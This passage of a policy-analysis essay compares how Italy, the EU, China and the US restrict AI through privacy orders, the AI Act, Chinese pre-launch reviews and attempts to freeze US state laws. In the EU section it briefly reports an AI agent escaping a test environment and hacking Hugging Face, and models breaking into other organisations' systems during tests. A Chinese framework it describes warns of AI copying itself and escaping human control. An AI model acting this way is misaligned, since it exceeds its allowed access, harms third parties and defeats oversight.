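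ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had agreed to make its privacy policy and opt-out form easier to find, and to add a form that let people anywhere in the EU refuse the use of their data for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. One national regulator had changed a product well beyond Italy in about four weeks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) harshly criticises Europe's record on fines but credits the Garante with forcing these changes.

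### The fine and its annulment

The investigation continued for another year and a half, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach, had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, and had not informed people properly or checked their ages. It also found that OpenAI had not run the information campaign required by the 2023 order.

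OpenAI appealed the fine on ten grounds, and Tribunale di Roma (2026) examined only the first, which concerned jurisdiction. If a company has its only EU base in one member state, the GDPR makes that state's authority the lead regulator for data processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. But on 15 February 2024, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base. The Garante had not yet reached a final decision, and the Rome court held that it should have sent the case to Ireland at that point. The court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026.

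The Garante had argued that it still had jurisdiction over violations completed before February 2024. The judge rejected this, partly because a court would then have to examine the violations before it could determine which authority could punish them. The judge therefore did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga worry that Ireland may have no power over conduct before it became the lead regulator, in which case nobody can judge the launch of ChatGPT. In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court.

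The judgment also gives national authorities some reason to prefer urgent orders. The court noted that any national authority may still take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, even if another country's authority leads the case. A regulator that acts quickly can thus keep a power that it would lose if it investigated for eighteen months and heard the company first. However, urgent orders are temporary and cannot replace a fine.

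### DeepSeek and the question of exception

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular across the world in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it which data they collected and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer wholly inadequate and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data at once. It relied on privacy law, as it had with OpenAI. Within days, Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices on national security grounds.

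OpenAI negotiated and was back within weeks. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes the DeepSeek ban as still in force in March 2026, because the company would not engage with the GDPR's requirements. The two orders began in much the same way but lasted for different lengths of time, mostly because the companies responded differently.

Neither order looks much like securitisation in the Copenhagen School's sense. The Garante used powers it already had to protect people's data, and children in the case of ChatGPT, and did not claim that Italy's survival was at stake. Stanzione did issue the ChatGPT order without the panel, without hearing OpenAI and without explaining the urgency. But the hearing and the panel's vote followed within nine days, and OpenAI knew the legal objections and how to appeal, and soon learned the conditions for returning. The order was quite strict while it lasted, but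 its procedure was only slightly exceptional, closer to a health inspector closing a restaurant kitchen and hearing the owner afterwards than to a state of emergency.

Ireland's data protection authority acted quickly but more carefully, by putting its case to a judge, whereas Stanzione needed only his own signature. In August 2024 the Irish authority made an urgent application to the High Court to stop X, the social media company, from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September.

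The DeepSeek order is harder to classify. It has a legal basis, and the companies can end it by accepting that the GDPR applies to them and complying. But for users and developers, a provisional order still in force after more than a year has much the same effect as a permanent ban. A regulator should eventually replace such an order with a reasoned final decision.

### The AI Act: restriction by ordinary legislation

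The EU's AI Act sets different rules for different levels of risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, spent three years amending it, and it entered into force in August 2024. The rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, were a late addition that became more urgent after the release of ChatGPT.

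| Category | Examples | What the Act requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school; scraping faces from the internet for recognition databases | A ban, in some cases with exceptions | Since February 2025 |
| High-risk systems | Tools for hiring, credit scoring or border control; AI in medical devices | Risk management, sound data, records and human oversight | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
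| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT and Claude | Technical documentation and a copyright policy; for the most powerful, safety testing and incident reports as well | Since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

Separate rules require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label some AI-generated content.

The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The Commission argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The delay affects the part of the Act that deals most directly with everyday harms, such as biased hiring, while the rules for the most powerful models are already in force. The pressure for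 delay came mainly from worries about cost and competitiveness, so warnings of extinction probably did not cause it, though it may seem to confirm the complaint that talk of catastrophe pushes present harms aside.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can then require a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face New EU AI Crackdown as Regulators Gain Enforcement Power* (2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of annual global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge these fines before the EU's Court of Justice.

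These powers are much stronger than those of the British and American AI institutes, though the Act still does not require companies to get a licence before releasing a model. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, and that the Commission could interview the companies' staff and had opened a channel for whistleblowers. But the powers may be difficult to use. The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

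### A first test for the Commission

A reason to use the new powers arose before they took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three other organisations during cybersecurity tests. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that the EU had learned of the first incident "from a corporate blog".

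By October the AI Office was making formal inquiries. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. The Act exempts some research and testing before a product reaches the market, and both companies said the hacks had happened during tests. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays inside a laboratory, but is harder to defend once the experiment has broken into another company's servers.

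On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers. More than four months after the first disclosure, it had therefore not moved beyond requests for information, whereas the Garante had suspended ChatGPT ten days after a much smaller incident. The slower procedure gave the companies time to respond and their lawyers time to contest the Commission's authority. It also left both companies without new restrictions under the Act for those four months.

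### Security concerns inside EU regulation

The Commission's first big inquiry under these powers is about hacking, although the same rules also cover copyright and documentation. This fits an argument Mügge made in *The securitization of the EU’s digital tech regulation* (2023), when the Act was still a proposal. Other scholars had described a "regulatory security state", in which governments pursue security by writing rules for private firms, because the firms own the technology and understand it better than officials do. Mügge argues that security concerns are also entering areas of regulation that used to deal with trade, competition and product safety.

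Mügge uses "securitisation" more loosely than the Copenhagen School. He means giving security priority over other ways of looking at a technology, such as individual rights or economic gain, whether or not anyone sets aside normal procedures. AI is especially open to this because many of its abilities have both civilian and military uses. An object-recognition program, for example, can sort parcels or pick targets. If officials treat every doubtful case as a security matter, a wide range of ordinary software falls under security rules. Officials also find it hard to judge what AI can do, which makes it easier for companies to sell them systems they don't need or press for rules that serve the companies' interests.

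Mügge writes that security enters AI regulation through policing, where governments want exceptions for tools such as facial recognition, and through rivalry between states. The EU had presented its "human-centric" approach as an alternative to American reliance on companies and Chinese state surveillance, but many in Washington wanted Europe to join an alliance against China. Mügge warned that such an alliance could stifle the European approach. It would also weaken the EU's main source of influence, access to its large market, because a government that opens or closes its market for security reasons can no longer trade that access for other concessions.

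The warning about an American alliance looks weaker now that the Trump administration has attacked European technology rules as a burden on American companies. The argument about policing is more convincing. The AI Act bans the police from using real-time facial recognition in public, but allows exceptions, for example to find a kidnapping victim or prevent a terrorist attack. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use. In urgent cases the police may start first and request approval within 24 hours, so this ordinary law contains a small emergency procedure.

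Sander (2026), in *Constructing Security for the Twin Transitions*, asks whose security EU laws protect. The article examines where AI and climate policy meet in three laws: the AI Act, the Digital Services Act on online platforms and the Critical Raw Materials Act on minerals. Sander treats each law as a story, with a setting, characters, a plot and a moral. The EU appears as a hero that defends rights, democracy and the environment, but its fatal flaw, as in a tragedy, is that it recognises only some dangers. Sander calls the result "tragic governance".

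Sander argues that the AI Act neglects migrants, because it helps to legitimise the use of AI to deter people from crossing borders and overlooks how Europe extends its border controls into other countries. Parts of the Act support this reading. It classes many AI tools for migration and asylum as high-risk, which lets agencies use them subject to conditions, and agencies register them in a non-public section of the EU's database. Sander also looks for "footholds", provisions that critics could use to contest the dominant idea of security.

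This method is better at showing what a law leaves out than what it does. Another reader might call the same text a compromise rather than a tragedy, and Sander accepts that these laws are too recent for anyone to know how they will turn out. Whether the Act harms migrants will depend on what border agencies buy and what courts allow. Still, Sander and Mügge together show that appeals to security can also free governments from restrictions, which a study of bans on companies would miss.

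### The exemption for national security

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military systems, and member states later pushed to add national security. They had a serious legal argument, because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each state. But the Act does not define national security, so a government can try to escape the Act's duties by saying a system is for that purpose.

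Prabu and Wisniak (2026), who both work for a non-profit that campaigns on civil liberties, argue in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* that courts should enforce this boundary. They point out that the EU's Court of Justice has linked national security to activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. In cases about the storage of phone and internet records, it also required a threat to be "genuine and present or foreseeable". Nobody yet knows whether judges will apply the same test to AI.

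Since 2017, Spain has used a program called BOSCO to decide who gets help with electricity bills. Civio, a civil society group, asked to see its source code in 2018, and the government refused, partly on national security grounds. Seven years later, in 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access. The dispute began before the AI Act, but it shows how broadly officials can interpret "national security" and that a court can reject their claim.

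France loosened a restriction on its own use of AI surveillance without using the national security exemption. In April 2023 its parliament passed a law for the 2024 Paris Olympics that let the police and other services experiment with AI cameras, which scan crowds for events such as a surge of people or an abandoned bag. The government said the cameras were needed to keep the public safe at the Games, but parliament debated the law in the usual way and barred facial recognition. Prabu and Wisniak stress that France did not invoke national security, but they fear that governments will use similar arguments to defend later systems.

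Civil society groups also made the doubtful claim that the AI Act prohibits such cameras. The Act's ban concerns identifying people by their bodies or faces, and these cameras were meant to detect events. The groups' warning that exceptional surveillance would become normal is more convincing, because the experiment was due to run until March 2025, more than six months after the Games ended, and the government has since tried to extend it.

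## China: AI as a threat to social stability

China's government promotes AI as a national priority but also restricts it as a possible danger to social stability. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the central government is the securitising actor and those groups are the audience. The government wanted their help in building AI, whereas most securitising actors want to stop something.

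Zeng traces China's security message about AI to its leaders' long-standing fears of falling behind in technology and of losing control at home, which would threaten the regime's survival. Foreign powers with better weapons repeatedly defeated China in the nineteenth century. Rivalry with the United States has made both fears worse. Zeng warns that the message persuades people inside China but could make policy inward-looking and nationalistic, which would hurt the AI industry the government wants to build.

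China at first treated AI as vital to the nation but placed few limits on it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era", a time of state planning, heavy investment and minimal regulation. China then began regulating algorithms, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) writes that the chatbot's success made Chinese officials anxious about losing the technological race and about threats to the Party's ideology and rule. They responded with rules meant to preserve stability at home while Chinese companies caught up.

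### What "social stability" means

In Chinese official usage, social stability (*shehui wending*) means the absence of unrest, such as strikes, street protests and ethnic conflict, and of rumours or online campaigns that might lead to it. It also means continued Communist Party rule, because officials assume that China would be unstable without the Party. Deng Xiaoping made "stability overrides everything" a maxim of government around the time of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Since 2014, Xi Jinping has placed stability within a broad doctrine of national security that covers the economy, culture and technology as well as the army. The doctrine rests on "political security", which chiefly means Party rule.

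Social stability is an unusually elastic referent object. Unlike a state's survival of an invasion, it is a matter of degree, so rulers can always want more of it and the threat never quite ends. The threat can also come from many sources, and officials have begun to treat job losses as one of them. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that the government plans to monitor AI's effect on employment and to protect displaced workers.

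China's main rules on chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), both restrict AI and promote it. The English version in AGORA, a database of AI laws, forbids content "undermining national unity and social stability", in a list that also covers subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. But the Measures also commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", and they encourage companies to develop Chinese chips, share computing power and open up public data for training. Because they name no adversary and set no deadline, they mostly frame AI as a risk rather than a threat, even though what they protect includes the state itself.

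### What a company must do before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads the writing of most AI rules. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs.

| Rules | In force | Lead agency | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | CAC | File details of the algorithm |
| Deep synthesis (deepfakes and similar) | January 2023 | CAC | Label synthetic content, verify users' identities |
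| Generative AI | August 2023 | CAC | Security assessment and filing |
| Labelling of AI content | September 2025 | CAC | Visible labels and hidden markers in the file |
| Ethics review | 2026 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Committee review before a project starts |
| Human-like AI companions | July 2026 | CAC | Safety assessment before launch |

The 2023 Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public. Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm. The Measures do not define this phrase, but a 2018 regulation applied it to forums, blogs, chat groups and live streams, and in practice regulators apply it to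 most public chatbots. The wording shows that regulators worry a service might change what many people think or help them act together.

A filing formally only informs the regulator, but it works much like a licence because cyberspace officials examine the model before launch and the CAC publishes lists of the services that have passed. Under a February 2024 technical standard from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, companies need a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test their models. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions that the company has marked as unacceptable, but no more than 5% of a separate set that it ought to answer, including some on Chinese politics and history. The second requirement stops companies from passing with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.

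If the service produces illegal content after launch, the company must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and tell the authorities. It must also act against and report users who break the law. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. If other laws provide no penalty, regulators can warn the company and order corrections, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

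Seven bodies signed the Measures, including the ministries for education, industry and public security, and each supervises AI in its own field. The CAC gained the most power, because it runs the filing system and can have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks the rules. Zou and Zhang, two legal scholars, describe the Measures as focusing particularly on the safety and security of information content. This fits the regulators' powers, which are much better suited to controlling what a chatbot tells the public than to checking what a model could do in a laboratory.

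Companies and experts had some influence. The April 2023 draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, while the final text calls for effective measures to improve the data. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points to an interview in which Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, discusses how experts shaped such changes.

Labelling has become a main focus of enforcement, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Since September 2025, companies have had to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated material and a hidden marker in the file, and platforms have had to check for them. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalised the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking labelling rules. Labels help people recognise fraud as well as political rumours,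 and the EU's AI Act also requires some, so the duty is not unique to one-party states.

### Emergency planning and the fear of losing control

In February 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a revised national emergency plan that listed AI security among the risks officials should prepare for, along with epidemics and cyberattacks. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes an article that commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Both texts put AI on the agenda of senior officials, but neither gives AI companies a detailed new duty comparable to the security assessment of 2023.

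Chinese regulators also describe a danger much like the one in the Western statements of 2023. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this language to a framework issued in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The framework said nobody could rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. A September 2025 version added that AI's intelligence might suddenly leap before this happened. An expert commentary on the CAC's website then referred to risks that threaten human survival, which makes humanity the referent object. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

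Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made a more conventional threat claim in September 2026. He wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and he called for much stronger AI security. Chen, who heads an intelligence service, was warning of a foreign danger, as is usual in threat framing.

The risks described in the strongest language have so far led to the weakest duties. The frameworks are guidance, although a third version, published in September 2026, extended their scope to open-source models and agents. According to ChinAI's summary of the interview with Zhang, China's rules for frontier models depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting promptly to the government, and do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. China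 therefore relies largely on developers to control models that might escape them, though it requires an assessment for chatbots that might mislead the public.

### Companions, agents and other rules of 2026

The newest binding rules that require providers to seek official review before launch concern AI companions. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to offer continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Customer-service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt.

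Before launch, the provider must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office. The report must cover training data, users' ages, the protection of children and old people, and how the provider responds when a user is in crisis. The provider must repeat the assessment after a major technical change and when the service reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that an app has completed the process before they list it, so private companies do part of the enforcement.

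Many of the rules concern individual harm. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and they must remind users who show signs of dependence to reflect on their use after every two continuous hours. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The rules also set political standards for companion apps, which must not incite "group confrontation", illegal religious activity or "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts that challenge its version of history. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) lists the CAC's official aims as healthy development, national security, the public interest and the protection of people's rights.

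The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, even when a violation endangers somebody's life and causes harm. That is trivial for a large company, but regulators can also stop new registrations or close the service.

The agencies' December 2025 draft covered all human-like AI and required a person to take over a conversation in situations such as a suicide threat, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The final version narrowed the scope and dropped the takeover requirement, which companies would have struggled to meet at scale. But it made protection for children stricter, with different modes for different ages and parental consent for users under 14.

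In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. New ethics rules from the industry ministry and nine other institutions state that universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects with ethical risks before they proceed.

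China is preparing more rules. In April the CAC asked for comments on a draft about digital avatars, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* notes, and on 26 November the National Data Administration asked for comments on a draft about data and AI, according to Sina's *国家数据局：人工智能企业不得侵害他人隐私、商业秘密、著作权等合法权益* (2026). The government also plans laws on data, computing power and algorithms. Whether China needs a single AI law is still disputed. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted one, but two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against it, partly on the grounds that a comprehensive law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

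### Comparing the vocabulary of three governments

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares the words used around AI safety in American, European and Chinese policy documents from 2023 to 2025. The documents include the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but Guo and Zhang do not say how many there are in total.

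They first joined fixed phrases such as "high risk" into single terms. Then they moved a window 15 terms wide through the texts and recorded which terms fell into it together. For each pair they calculated normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures whether two terms appear together more often than chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

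Here *P(x)* is the share of windows that contain term *x*, and *P(x,y)* is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the terms always occur together. Guo and Zhang removed weak pairs, kept some links to key terms such as "AI" based on raw counts, and drew the remaining pairs as a network.

The study uses two main measures of a term's place in the network. Degree centrality is the share of other terms that a term is linked to, and the study treats it as a sign of what a government thinks it is regulating. Eigenvector centrality is high when a term's neighbours are well connected, and the study treats it as a sign of how the government regulates.

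| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | "high risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | "conformity assessment" (0.455) | "education" (0.437) | "generation and synthesis" (0.484) |
| Closest neighbour of "safety" or *anquan* (NPMI) | "health" (0.517) | "robustness" (0.383) | "stability" (0.242) |

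Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system whose risks each sector manages, and China treats it as infrastructure that must support social order. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that governments use the same words for different things and so can agree on "AI safety" without agreeing on what to regulate.

The Chinese finding fits the text of the 2023 Measures, but it is based on few occurrences. Each occurrence of a term normally falls into 15 successive windows. In the published counts, "stability" appears in 135 windows of the Chinese texts, which suggests about nine occurrences, and "robustness" appears in 15 windows of the American texts, which suggests one. The European result is firmer, since "health" appears in 975 windows.

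Guo and Zhang also call *anquan* a "super-node" that connects technical terms with political ones. But it has the same degree centrality as "safety" in the other two networks. Its betweenness score, which measures how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others, is only 0.05, compared with 0.29 for "algorithm". Safety and security appear to merge partly because *anquan* means both. The high eigenvector scores for "generation", "content", "identifier" and "add" may largely reflect the labelling rules, which repeat those words in the same phrases.

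Even with a larger collection, a network would link "AI" to "stability" whether a sentence presents AI as a danger to stability or as a way to maintain it. Nor would it show whether an audience accepted that AI was a threat, which procedure officials followed or how they enforced a rule. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from practice, but they assume from the start that all three governments have securitised AI. The claim of incommensurability also seems too strong, because Chinese frameworks describe AI escaping human control in much the same terms as Western researchers do, and the American and Chinese governments have begun talks on AI.

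### If prior approval is routine, what is the exception?

China's rules on chatbots and AI companions are strict but ordinary by the standards of its rulemaking. The agencies published drafts, received comments, changed the text and gave companies weeks or months to prepare. Prior review was not new either, because China had long controlled who could publish books or run a news site, and its security assessments for online services predate ChatGPT.

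China's use of ordinary law to restrict AI fits poorly with the Copenhagen School's theory, which defines securitisation by a break with normal procedure. Bigo's approach fits better because it treats forms, filings and inspections as part of security. The closest European parallel is the French waiting zones, which also restrict people under ordinary law.

But the ordinary rules leave officials wide discretion. The CAC can ask agencies to take "other necessary measures" against a foreign AI service, and it can demand a new assessment of a companion app in circumstances the rules do not list. Regulators can also change how strictly they enforce the rules. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that enforcement on AI and online platforms became much more intense in late 2025. Under Chinese law, a company can sue over a penalty but cannot ask a court to strike down the underlying rule. Officials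 can therefore act within the ordinary rules to do things that would require emergency powers elsewhere.

Seloom (2025), in *Securitising AI*, describes a similar pattern in Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as "routine exceptionality", meaning that exceptional measures become normal in everyday administration. The study examines national AI strategies, surveillance systems and the policing of very large events. Seloom argues that AI helps rulers in all three countries to present themselves as modern and also gives them a means of control, through predictive policing and biometric surveillance that public bodies and private suppliers run together.

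Official ethics codes do little to prevent this. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* observes that Gulf frameworks for ethical AI resemble the EU's AI Act on the surface but exempt security uses from their provisions on responsible use. The EU also has an exemption for national security, so the difference is partly one of degree, though European courts are more likely to test the limits of such an exemption.

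Seloom's idea only partly fits the Chinese rules. The Gulf study is about governments that use AI to watch people, while the Chinese rules control companies that offer AI to the public. The Chinese government also uses AI for surveillance, but under other laws. China's prior review of AI services also wasn't introduced for a particular event, so researchers can't check whether it outlasts one, as they can with cameras installed for a sporting event such as the Paris Olympics.

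The phrase also creates a problem of definition, because a measure that everybody expects and officials apply every day is not exceptional in the usual sense. The phrase makes sense only if the researcher says what the measure is an exception to. The 2023 Measures are routine by the standard of earlier Chinese practice. They can still be called exceptional by a general standard, such as a right to clear reasons and an independent court, because the whole system permanently gives officials powers that democracies usually reserve for emergencies. The word "exceptionality" therefore depends on the general standard, and using it is a judgement about the political system more than about AI.

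### Whether Western concepts fit

Some scholars doubt that securitisation theory should be applied outside Europe. Claire Wilkinson, who applied it to Kyrgyzstan in 2007, argued that it relies on European assumptions about the state and about people's freedom to speak in public. In China, citizens and legislators have little chance to openly reject a claim that something is a threat, so their silence is weak evidence that they accept it.

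Juha Vuori, a Finnish political scientist, replied in 2008 with a study of China. He argued that authoritarian governments also need obedience and some legitimacy. They use security language to break rules, he argued, but may also use it to deter opponents, justify past actions or tighten control over subordinates. Zeng's account of AI fits this broader version well, because the cooperation of local officials and companies matters. They are an audience even if none of them can vote against the policy.

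Forsyth, in *Book Review*, raises a different objection to Zeng's book on Chinese AI. Forsyth thinks securitisation requires a unified national government, but Zeng describes a decentralised system in which local governments and companies drove much of AI policy. Forsyth misreads the theory, which requires only an actor with some authority and an audience. Some decentralisation makes Zeng's argument more plausible, because a central government that controlled everything would hardly need to persuade local officials.

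Forsyth is more convincing in suggesting that policy may begin locally and later come under central direction. Bartley likewise argues that the older picture of a fragmented state fits less well as the Party securitises strategic technologies and Beijing presses local governments and companies to follow national security goals. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, still find that the state and companies collaborate more than the usual top-down account suggests, and Wu (2025) describes technology companies as co-regulators in both China and the United States. The relaxed companion rules support their view, at least where a requirement is costly and politically harmless. Companies probably have much less room to bargain over content that the Party regards as a threat to its rule.

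## Rivalry with China as an argument against regulation: the attempts to freeze US state AI laws

In Washington, the fear of falling behind China has become an argument for fewer AI rules, even though China's government reviews chatbots before their launch despite its own fear of falling behind the United States. Since 2025, President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have repeatedly tried to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws, partly on the grounds that those laws would help China. In this version of the security argument, the referent object is America's lead in AI, and the urgent measure is to remove oversight.

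### The ten-year freeze

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill. The open letter of 2023, by contrast, had asked for a six-month halt to AI training. According to DLA Piper, the moratorium covered "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, such as software that screens job applicants. States could still have enforced laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, as the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains. Congress had no general AI law to replace the state laws that the moratorium would have suspended.

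Supporters linked the freeze to competition with China. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee behind the clause, said it would protect the country from state laws that could "jeopardize our technological leadership", according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement* quotes the legal writers Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who had argued in Lawfare that the growing number of state bills could hold American companies back just as competition with China was intensifying. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a more practical complaint, telling the Senate that his company could hardly comply with 50 different sets of rules.

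Some people who favour AI regulation agreed with the practical complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2025) accepted that a single national standard could spare small companies high compliance costs, but the House clause contained no such standard.

Republicans used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. The Senate version therefore tied the freeze to federal money for broadband. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that $500 million in new money was at stake, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said that later wording endangered the whole $42 billion programme. Committee Democrats also had to ask in writing for a markup, the session where members debate and amend a text. Reconciliation is a regular way to pass budgets,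 but it gave a ten-year limit on state power less scrutiny than a separate bill would have received.

The opposition crossed party lines and included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that Republican dissenters worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. One of them, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, agreed with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, to cut the freeze to five years and exempt certain laws. The deal collapsed on the final night of voting, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes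 to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

In the Copenhagen School's terms, this was a failed securitising move, because the enabling audience refused its consent. But senators rejected the argument about China less thoroughly than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove the freeze once it was clear he had lost. Cantwell disputed the freeze more than its aim, since she said Congress could now write a federal framework that protected consumers and also strengthened American leadership in AI.

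### The executive order and what followed

The Carnegie Endowment thought the defeat might deter lawmakers from trying again soon. But by November, House Republican leaders were considering attaching a similar measure to the annual defence bill, according to the Center for American Progress report *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. In the US, "preemption" means federal law overriding state law.

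On 11 December 2025 Trump acted without Congress and signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). Its opening section describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy" and calls state regulation an obstacle to winning it. Trump gave federal agencies several tasks:

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
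- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to part of the broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when its own statute overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- Trump's advisers had to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but leave those on child safety and on states' own use of AI.

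Trump's executive order relied on lawsuits, grants and agency statements, which are all ordinary tools. It could not cancel state laws, and Trump did not claim emergency powers. The funding condition comes closest to an exceptional measure, because Trump told an agency to link broadband money to state AI laws five months after the Senate had removed such a link. The order also increased the influence of the president's special adviser for AI and crypto, then David Sacks, whom agencies had to consult at nearly every step. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) names Sacks among the supporters of the failed moratorium.

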